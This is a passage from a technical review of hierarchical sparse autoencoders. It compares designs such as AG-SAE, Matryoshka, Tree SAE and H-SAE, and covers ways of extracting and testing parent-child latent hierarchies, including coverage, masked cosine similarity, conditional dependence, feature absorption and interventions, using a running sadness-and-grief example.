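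On Gemma 2 2B, 65 per cent of AG-SAE's latents had neither parents nor children, 12 per cent were roots, 18 per cent had one parent and 5 per cent had several, so almost a quarter of the latents with any parent had more than one. Shen and colleagues also trained the rival designs. In the table, the absorption figures are for first letters, and the last column gives the share of single-parent links that a language model judged meaningful without being told which design they came from.

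| Design, as trained by Shen and colleagues | Active latents per token | Absorption (%) | Variance explained (%) | Links judged meaningful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, links added afterwards | 50.0 | 51.4 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| Matryoshka SAE, links added as a tree | 50.0 | 12.7 | 68.0 | 24.3 |
| Feature forest | 50.0 | 10.2 | 66.5 | 56.9 |
| Tree SAE | 40.8 | 5.1 | 66.3 | 23.3 |
| AG-SAE | 50.1 | 9.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 |

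Less absorption clearly does not mean more meaningful links. Tree SAE has the least absorption and the fewest meaningful links, while the ordinary SAE has by far the most absorption and the second most meaningful links. The researchers searched for links in the ordinary SAE among the same kinds of parent sets as in AG-SAE, so much of AG-SAE's advantage on this measure may come from how it chooses links rather than how it trains the dictionary. The figures also come from the team behind one of the competing methods. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAE finds many more coherent pairs than earlier designs, which is hard to reconcile with the 23 per cent here. AG-SAE also leads on two other measures, by about 7 and 5 percentage points for single-parent links and by about 62 and 26 points for links with several parents, but these measures closely resemble the conditions it uses to select parents.

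The method's conditions limit how well it can repair absorption. If the grief latent has absorbed sadness completely, the two never fire together, so the sadness latent fails the first condition and the repair never starts. AG-SAE may partly avoid this because it uses dictionaries of four sizes, and a broad sadness latent could survive in a smaller one. A complete repair would also be a problem, because a nostalgia latent that kept only $n$ would score $1 - 3 = -2$ with each of its parents, and the next round would drop both links. In the experiment, the number of latents with parents rose from 3,125 to 7,091 over five rounds, so the children presumably keep much of their parents' content. In a separate test, a single repair step lowered absorption in an ordinary SAE from 42 to 28 per cent.

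In one of the multi-parent links, the child fires on references to an appellant in legal text. Its three parents fire on appellate phrases, on forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and on parties to a lawsuit. All three parents were active on 442 of the child's 484 tokens, and the child was active on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents were. The child is therefore nearly the intersection of its parents, like "bittersweet" in the lattice of pleasant and sad texts. This is good evidence for a graph over a tree, but weaker evidence for a hierarchy of kinds, because a latent composed of several simpler properties, such as the Einstein latent that meta-SAEs decomposed, would also have several parents.

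AG-SAE's latents also affected the model more strongly than an ordinary SAE's. For each letter of the alphabet, Shen and colleagues selected the latent that best predicted words beginning with it, then added or ablated that latent. The average effect on the model's score for the letter was 14 per cent larger for additions and 21 per cent larger for ablations, and both effects were larger for 21 of the 26 letters. This would be expected if latents for individual words captured less of the information about the letter.

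### Untested on emotions

Nobody seems to have tested any of these designs on a hierarchy of emotions. The closest evidence comes from Bussmann and colleagues, who tested Matryoshka SAEs on 35 yes-or-no tasks from five domains, including sentiment. A latent that separates positive from negative text could do well on that domain even if the dictionary had no useful latents for sadness or grief.

The results for first letters may not carry over to emotions. Gates and single parents do no harm when concepts nest perfectly, as words do under their first letters, but emotions can be mixed and their hierarchy may have exceptions. An H-SAE would represent a mixture of grief and loneliness as only one of the two, and a Tree SAE would represent all grief as sad.

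A Matryoshka SAE imposes less structure than either, so it is a better starting point. Bussmann and colleagues trained theirs on Gemma 2 2B, the model in which Shu and colleagues found the largest overlap between anger and disgust. Researchers could repeat that measurement on a Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE of the same width and sparsity, without the filter that removes general latents. If anger and disgust shared more latents in the Matryoshka SAE, and fear did not share them to the same extent, absorption would be a likely reason that their common parent was hidden in the ordinary SAE.

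## Extracting a hierarchy from a trained dictionary and testing it

Neither an ordinary SAE nor a Matryoshka SAE records which latent is the parent of which, so researchers have to identify these links after training. They run the dictionary on a large set of inputs, see which latents fire together, and link the pairs that pass some test. The tests differ enough that the same pair can pass one and fail another.

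### One pair of latents, several tests

Suppose researchers run an SAE on 10,000 passages, and a latent labelled "sadness" fires on 900 of them, a latent labelled "grief" on 200, and both on 130. The coverage is $130/200 = 0.65$. If the latents fired independently, we would expect $900 \times 200 / 10{,}000 = 18$ joint firings, so they fire together about seven times as often as chance predicts. The association is strong, but inclusion fails on 70 of the 200 passages where "grief" fires, or 35 per cent.

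This link would narrowly fail the 70 per cent threshold that Zhang, Lin and colleagues used. With 200 passages, the standard error of the coverage is about 3 percentage points, so the coverage could easily exceed the threshold in another sample.

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, weight each input by how strongly the child latent fires:

$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{x:\, f_p(x) > 0} f_c(x)}{\sum_{x} f_c(x)} ,$$

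where $f_p$ and $f_c$ are the activations of the parent and the child. If the grief latent has an average strength of 3 on the 130 joint passages and 1 on the other 70, the weighted coverage is $390/460 \approx 0.85$. If the strengths are the other way round, it is only $130/340 \approx 0.38$.

Comparing weighted and unweighted coverage gives a quick first hint about the cause of the gap. In the partially absorbing dictionaries described in *A is for Absorption*, the sadness latent fires at $a - \delta b$, where $a$ is the amount of sadness in the text, $b$ is the amount of whatever grief adds, and $\delta$ is the degree of absorption. For a given $a$, the sadness latent stops firing when $b$ is large, which is also when the grief latent fires strongly. Absorption therefore tends to make weighted coverage lower than unweighted coverage. Higher weighted coverage suggests that the exceptions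 are mostly weak firings of the grief latent, which may mean little.

The unit used to count joint firings also matters. Wittenmayer and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on small patches of images, because latents for fields and cows often fire on the same photograph though neither concept includes the other. The equivalent for text is to count by token instead of by passage. In a long passage, the sadness latent may fire on one sentence and the grief latent on another about a different person, and counting by passage would record this as a joint firing.

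Human raters judged most of the linked pairs to be mostly or fully related. To check direction, Wittenmayer and colleagues asked a language model which concept in each pair was the parent. Among pairs that were consistent and related, its answer matched the link in about 80 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The check therefore did not support the direction of about one in five of these links.

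Masked cosine similarity, which Bricken and colleagues introduced, compares the strengths of two latents as well as whether they fire. It is the cosine between their lists of activations, calculated only over inputs on which one of them fires. The original version calculates this once for each latent's inputs and takes the larger result, so it cannot show which latent is the parent. *Tree Methodology*, a note on how its author built an online display of latents, uses only the child's inputs:

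$$M(p \mid c) = \frac{\sum_{x} f_p(x)\, f_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x:\, f_c(x) > 0} f_p(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{x} f_c(x)^2}} .$$

If every latent always fires at the same strength, this is the square root of the coverage. For sadness and grief, it would be $\sqrt{0.65} \approx 0.81$, well above the author's threshold of 0.6. Under the same assumption, that threshold corresponds to a coverage of 0.36.

The author also multiplies the score by the child's maximum activation divided by the parent's, to exclude latents that hardly fire. If the grief latent peaks at 4 and the sadness latent at 8, the score falls to 0.40 and the link disappears. The author is not sure this step is necessary, and Cao and colleagues found it did not help. They compared four versions of masked cosine similarity on Tree SAEs. The best omitted the scaling and recorded only whether each latent fired, which makes it almost the same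 as plain coverage.

### The 70 passages where the sadness latent is silent

Absorption is one possible explanation for the gap. Another is that the latent labelled "grief" also responds to something else, such as funerals, and fires on cheerful or neutral passages about them. A third is that the passages express grief without sadness, as Rosch's account of fuzzy categories allows. The count of 130 out of 200 is compatible with all three.

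To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask readers who haven't seen the activations whether each of the 70 passages expresses grief and whether it expresses sadness. They could then run a sadness probe, trained on texts without grief, on the passages. After that, they could ablate the grief latent and measure how the probe's output changes.

| Explanation | Readers find | Sadness probe | Effect of ablating the grief latent |
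|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled grief latent | No grief | Usually negative | Little change in sadness |
| Grief without sadness | Grief but no sadness | Negative | Little change in sadness |
| Absorption | Both | Positive | Sadness falls |

Ablating the grief latent also removes its other content, so the test needs a control. Researchers can take the probe's direction out of the latent and repeat the ablation. If the effect disappears, as it did for the "short" latent in Gemma 2, the grief latent had been supplying the sadness information.

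The sadness latent could be the mislabelled one instead. If it responds only to first-person sadness, for example, it will miss many passages about other people's grief, but also passages about their loneliness. Absorption by the grief latent affects only passages where that latent fires, so researchers should compare how often the sadness latent misses sad passages with and without grief.

More than one explanation could apply. Suppose that readers find both grief and sadness in all 130 joint passages. In the other 70, they find both in 35, grief without sadness in 10, and no grief in 25. Then 175 passages express grief, and 165 of those, or 94 per cent, also express sadness. Grief nests almost entirely within sadness in this sample, even though the coverage between the latents is 0.65. If the probe detects sadness in the 35 passages, absorption probably explains half the gap but not the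 other half.

### Links that depend on other latents

Coverage measures each pair of latents separately. Transitive reduction deletes a direct link when a longer path connects the same two latents. This makes a graph easier to read but does not use the data behind the links. In the earlier example, it would keep the path from nostalgia through sadness to unpleasantness, which is misleading because no nostalgic text was unpleasant.

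A conditional-dependence graph uses more information. Two latents get a link only if one still helps to predict the other once the activations of the remaining latents are known. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, builds such graphs with the LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. For each latent $i$, it minimises

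$$\mathbb{E}\Big(f_i - \sum_{j \ne i} \beta_{ij} f_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j \ne i} |\beta_{ij}| ,$$

and the latents with nonzero coefficients are candidates for links. With tens of thousands of latents, this would be expensive, so the researchers first use the inputs on which latents fire to narrow down the candidates. They also repeat the procedure on resampled data and compare the links with those that chance would produce.

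In the nostalgia example, regressing unpleasantness on the other two latents would give sadness a positive coefficient and nostalgia a negative one, so the graph would show that nostalgia is an exception among sad texts. If every sad text were unpleasant, knowing that a sad text was also about grief would not help predict unpleasantness, and the direct link between grief and unpleasantness would rightly disappear.

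The researchers applied the method to Gemma Scope SAEs, using general web text and text about biology. The graphs were sparse and stable under resampling, and many neighbourhoods contained latents with related meanings. The method captures links that cosines between decoder directions and ordinary correlations between activations do not explain well. The graphs from the two kinds of text shared some structure, but each also had its own links, so a graph depends partly on the corpus used to build it.

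The regression method comes from *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006), which proves that it reliably recovers sparse graphs for variables with a joint normal distribution. The proof does not cover SAE activations, which are mostly zero and never negative. A more basic limitation is that conditional dependence is symmetric, so if grief helps to predict sadness, sadness also helps to predict grief. These graphs could remove unnecessary links from a hierarchy based on coverage, but they cannot show which of two linked features is the parent.

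### High coverage between unrelated latents

Cao and colleagues argue that even perfect coverage is not enough to show that one latent is the parent of another. In one of their Tree SAEs for GPT-2 small, a latent with no recognisable meaning fired on about 20 per cent of the test tokens. Its decoder direction was close to the main direction in which the model's activations vary. Many narrower latents fired only when this one did, so by coverage alone it was the parent of them all. Excluding very frequent latents would remove this case, but it would not remove the case where the latent for political words was placed under the latent for expressions of time, because the time latent fired much less often.

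In a Tree SAE, a child latent can be active only when its parent is, so these examples are weak evidence about other designs. But Cao and colleagues found a similar pair in a Matryoshka SAE, where coverage was 0.98 even though the two latents had no common meaning. In an ordinary TopK SAE, they examined five latents whose coverage by one parent was above 0.98, and all five were related to it.

To exclude unrelated pairs, they add what they call the reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to distinguish the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens, and take the probe's direction $d^*$ as the direction of the child's concept. The score for a pair is

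$$S = \min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p) ,$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent, and all vectors have length one. The score is high only if both latents help to reconstruct the child's concept. The time latent's direction has little in common with the probe for political words, so that pair scores low. In larger tests, Cao and colleagues required both latents to be among the five whose directions best matched the probe, out of more than 24,000.

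The reconstruction condition can also fail when used alone. For a latent that represents "Monday", the true parent was the third-best match for the probe. The second-best was a latent for numerical prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly". The coverage condition is needed to reject that latent, because Monday is not a kind of numerical prefix. Still, the two conditions tend to agree. In ordinary TopK SAEs, the children with the highest coverage were the most likely to meet the reconstruction condition, so high coverage is evidence of a link, but not conclusive.

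However, the result depends on what the probe learns. Suppose again that grieving texts have the activation $w_1 + w_2$, other sad texts have $w_1$, and the rest have 0. The probe that separates grief from everything else by the widest margin points along $w_2$, because only $w_2$ distinguishes grief from other sadness. Its dot product with the sadness latent's direction is zero, so the condition would reject a correct parent. Real activations are noisier, and the probe would probably retain some sadness, but it becomes less useful for identifying the parent as it gets better at isolating the child.

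One could avoid this by using the difference between the average activation on grieving texts and the average on all others. With the earlier proportions of 75, 20 and 5 per cent, this direction is proportional to $0.79\,w_1 + w_2$, and the pair scores 0.62. The score is the same in the absorbing dictionary, where the coverage is zero. Decoder directions can therefore help find parents that coverage misses because of absorption, but requiring both conditions, as Cao and colleagues do, would discard those pairs.

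### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Coverage and reconstruction apply to single links. Grandien and colleagues propose seven requirements for a whole hierarchy, each with a score that needs no human labels. In the table, $a_p$ and $a_c$ are the activations of a parent and a child.

| Requirement | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A latent stands for one recognisable concept | Average similarity of the images that activate it |
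| Hierarchical abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links where the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | Children of one parent resemble one another | Average similarity between the children's typical images |
| Activation implication | The parent fires whenever the child does | $P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$ |
| Activation dominance | The parent fires at least as strongly as the child | $P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\, a_c > 0)$ |
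| Frequent refinement | An active parent usually has an active child | $P(\text{some } a_c > 0 \mid a_p > 0)$ |
| Conditional correlation | The parent's strength rises with its children's | $\rho(a_p, \max_c a_c)$ over inputs with an active child |

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which measures whether two quantities rise together, whether or not the relation is a straight line.

For sadness and grief, the implication score equals the coverage, 0.65. If the sadness latent is at least as strong as the grief latent on 91 of the 130 joint passages, dominance is 0.70. With grief as the only child, the refinement score is $130/900 \approx 0.14$. If latents for loneliness and regret fire on another 250 of the sad passages, the refinement score rises to $380/900 \approx 0.42$.

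A low score is not always a fault. Grandien and colleagues point out that a parent can occur in a general form, or in a specific form that has no latent. For example, a text may be sad without being about grief, loneliness or regret. They also expect dominance to hold only on average, because a model may detect an egg in a photograph with more confidence than it identifies the egg as a chicken's.

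Dominance also has a problem if a dictionary stores the child as an offset from its parent. When an activation contains 2 units of sadness and 3 units of what grief adds to sadness, a faithful dictionary activates the sadness latent at 2 and the grief latent at 3. The pair fails the dominance test even though the grief latent has absorbed nothing. The score therefore depends on both absorption and how much the child adds.

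The abstractness score measures how general a latent is by how dissimilar the images that activate it are. This works well for clean categories. The score gave the right direction for 94 per cent of the links in the known hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But an incoherent latent also fires on dissimilar images, so the score cannot distinguish a general concept from noise.

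### Results for six designs

Grandien and colleagues applied these scores to six kinds of SAE trained on images: a TopK SAE, two Matryoshka SAEs (one with nested widths and one with nested sparsity levels), a Matching Pursuit SAE, an H-SAE, and EWG-SAE, which divides the latents into separate groups and penalises their errors and activity with different weights. The comparison does not include Tree SAE or the feature forest from *From Atoms to Trees*.

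The activations came from three models: CLIP, which learned from images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and the small multimodal model Gemma-4 E2B. Each dictionary had about 6,100 latents. The H-SAE has built-in links, but for the other designs the researchers had to build a graph. For CLIP and DINOv2, they did this with 500,000 images:

1. Discard latents that fire on fewer than 20 images.
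2. Link a child to a parent if the weighted coverage is at least 0.9.
3. Remove top-level latents with fewer than five descendants, and any latent that has at least 5 per cent of the dictionary as its children.
4. Apply transitive reduction.

They then calculated the scores on another 500,000 images. Some links pass the first two steps by luck. If a child fires on 20 images and its true coverage is 0.75, it still has about a 9 per cent chance of firing with the parent on 18 or more of them (ignoring the weights).

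The CLIP graphs varied greatly in size. The last column gives the average number of parents per child, calculated from the published counts.

| Design | Latents in the graph | Links | Latents at the third level or below | Parents per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 | 1.5 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 | 2.1 |
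| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Most of the hierarchies have only two levels. In all the graphs built from coverage, children average more than one parent even after transitive reduction, so forcing these graphs into trees would discard many links. The H-SAE has two levels and one parent per child by design.

Coverage produced no graph for the Matching Pursuit SAE, probably because selecting one latent makes the SAE less likely to select a similar one, so related latents rarely fire together. Grandien and colleagues obtained a graph of about 500 latents when they used masked cosine similarity instead, but its parents fired on only 12 per cent of their children's inputs, and the children were more specific than their parents in only 3 per cent of links. With Gemma-4, coverage did produce a graph in two of three training runs, but it contained only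 one parent and its children.

About a third of the ordinary TopK SAE's latents entered the graph. They scored surprisingly well on the measures of meaning (abstractness and sibling similarity), but parents and children did not consistently fire together. They fired together more consistently in the Matryoshka SAE with nested widths, but its links were no better than random at placing specific latents under general ones. This fits the comparison by Shen and colleagues, in which less absorption did not mean more meaningful links.

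The H-SAE had the opposite problem to the TopK SAE. It scored well on implication because its children fire only with their parents, and on refinement because its experts usually activate a child. But its latents' coherence was close to random and its abstractness score was close to 0. Grandien and colleagues looked at some of the children and found no consistent concept in the images that activated them. One parent, for instance, responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection with either. These children probably count as general only because they are noisy, so reversing every link would not repair the hierarchy. Muchane and colleagues developed the H-SAE for text, where it might produce better children.

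The SAE with nested sparsity levels gave the deepest graph and scored well on refinement, although its top-level parents rarely fired with their children. Some of its links are convincing, such as roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, and chickens under birds. Others are based on a word instead of a visual concept, such as swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool", probably because CLIP learned from captions.

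Some of that depth may come from redundancy. About 1,700 of the latents in this SAE had a Jaccard index above 0.5 with their closest sibling, meaning the two fired together on more than half of the inputs where either fired. Most of these latents were at lower levels. Nearly identical latents can easily meet a coverage threshold, so some of these links may connect duplicates. This design was also trained to reconstruct activations with anywhere from 64 to all 6,144 latents, which constrains the number of latents it uses less than a fixed limit of 64 does. That could explain both the better joint firing and the duplicates.

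The implication scores deserve little weight in this comparison. Except in the H-SAE, Grandien and colleagues kept only links with a weighted coverage of at least 0.9, then measured their coverage again. The second measurement is unweighted and uses new images, which guards against links that passed by chance, but the selection still largely determines the result. They acknowledge this, and the implication score fell substantially when they chose links by masked cosine similarity instead. A high score shows that the selected links are stable, but not how many true parents the threshold excluded, as it would when absorption lowers a parent's coverage.

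In the method's original use, Wittenmayer and colleagues counted firings on image patches to avoid linking things that merely appear together, such as cows and fields. Grandien and colleagues instead used one activation for the whole image with CLIP and DINOv2, and they did find some groups based on accidental association. For example, a parent feature for birds in open sky had children that covered pictures of the moon and plants. Changing the threshold or the model made little difference to the ranking of the designs, so these problems probably affect the individual links more than the comparison between designs.

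### Soft absorption

A coverage threshold removes most pairs with hard absorption, where the parent does not fire when the child does, but it does not remove soft absorption, where the parent still fires but more weakly as the child grows stronger. Grandien and colleagues use dominance and conditional correlation to look for soft absorption. The average correlation was positive for every design, but each also had a substantial number of parents with a negative correlation, meaning that the parent tended to fire more weakly when a child fired more strongly. Matryoshka training reduced hard absorption but did not remove this effect, and the H-SAE's built-in links did not prevent it.

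The correlation is an imperfect measure of soft absorption. If the sadness latent fires at $a - \delta b$ and the grief latent at $b$, then as long as both are active,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a - \delta b,\, b) = \mathrm{Cov}(a, b) - \delta\, \mathrm{Var}(b) .$$

If the amounts of sadness and loss vary independently in the network, a faithful dictionary gives a correlation of zero and any absorption makes it negative. But if sadness rises by one unit for every unit of loss, the correlation stays positive for any $\delta$ below 1. So the correlation can be positive despite considerable absorption, and a correlation near zero may simply reflect how the network represents the two concepts.

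Researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing the sadness latent with the output of a separate sadness probe on texts with increasing grief activation. If the latent weakens while the probe's output stays the same or rises, the dictionary is responsible. If both fall, the network itself represents less sadness in those texts. Grandien and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their negative correlations are good evidence that parent and child activations conflict, but weaker evidence that absorption is always the reason.

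Soft absorption matters even when a graph looks correct, because switching off the right parent latent may still leave most of the model's representation of sadness intact when it reads a text about grief. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse dictionary whose latents activate consistently might be more useful than a sparser one whose latents do not. Dorrell's result, that an optimal sparse dictionary cannot contain strictly nested latents, supports this suggestion.

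### Intervening on the parent

None of the scores shows that the network uses a parent latent as a general concept. Changing the latent and observing the model's output would test this. Changing a parent should have different effects from changing a child, so an intervention could also test the direction of a link. For a text about grief, the predictions are as follows.

| Intervention | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
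|---|---|---|
| Ablate the sadness latent | Less sadness, but still about loss | No effect, because the latent is already silent |
| Ablate the grief latent | Less about loss, but still sad | Less sadness and less about loss |

A further test is to add the sadness latent's direction to the model's activations on a neutral text. This should make both grief and loneliness more likely without changing the balance between them. If adding it strongly favours loneliness, the latent probably represents something narrower than sadness, or only the kinds of sadness that have no latent of their own.

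Interventions on groups of latents that fire together have worked for other concepts. Deng, Hu and colleagues found such groups for countries and for relations such as "capital city" in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. Ablating a group changed the model's answers predictably, and amplifying it produced answers that fitted the amplified country or relation instead of the one in the prompt. Amplifying a country and a relation together changed both parts of the answer. These results are much stronger evidence than joint firing that the groups affect the model's answers. The experiment shows how concepts combine, but because a country and a relation are two parts of a question, it doesn't show whether one concept includes the other.

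Wittenmayer and colleagues likewise removed "cake" from an image caption while keeping "drink", and then did the reverse. This shows that the two concepts can be controlled separately. To test a hierarchy, one would remove a parent concept, such as "ship", and check whether the caption still mentioned a sailboat.

Nobody seems to have run such a test on a general emotion and its children. Shu and colleagues ablated and amplified latents for six emotions, and Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with 35 emotion vectors, but neither study compared the effects of a parent with those of its children. The models and dictionaries that Shu and colleagues used are public. Among the general latents that the study filtered out, researchers could look for one that is active on both grief and loneliness, then ablate it on texts about each emotion.
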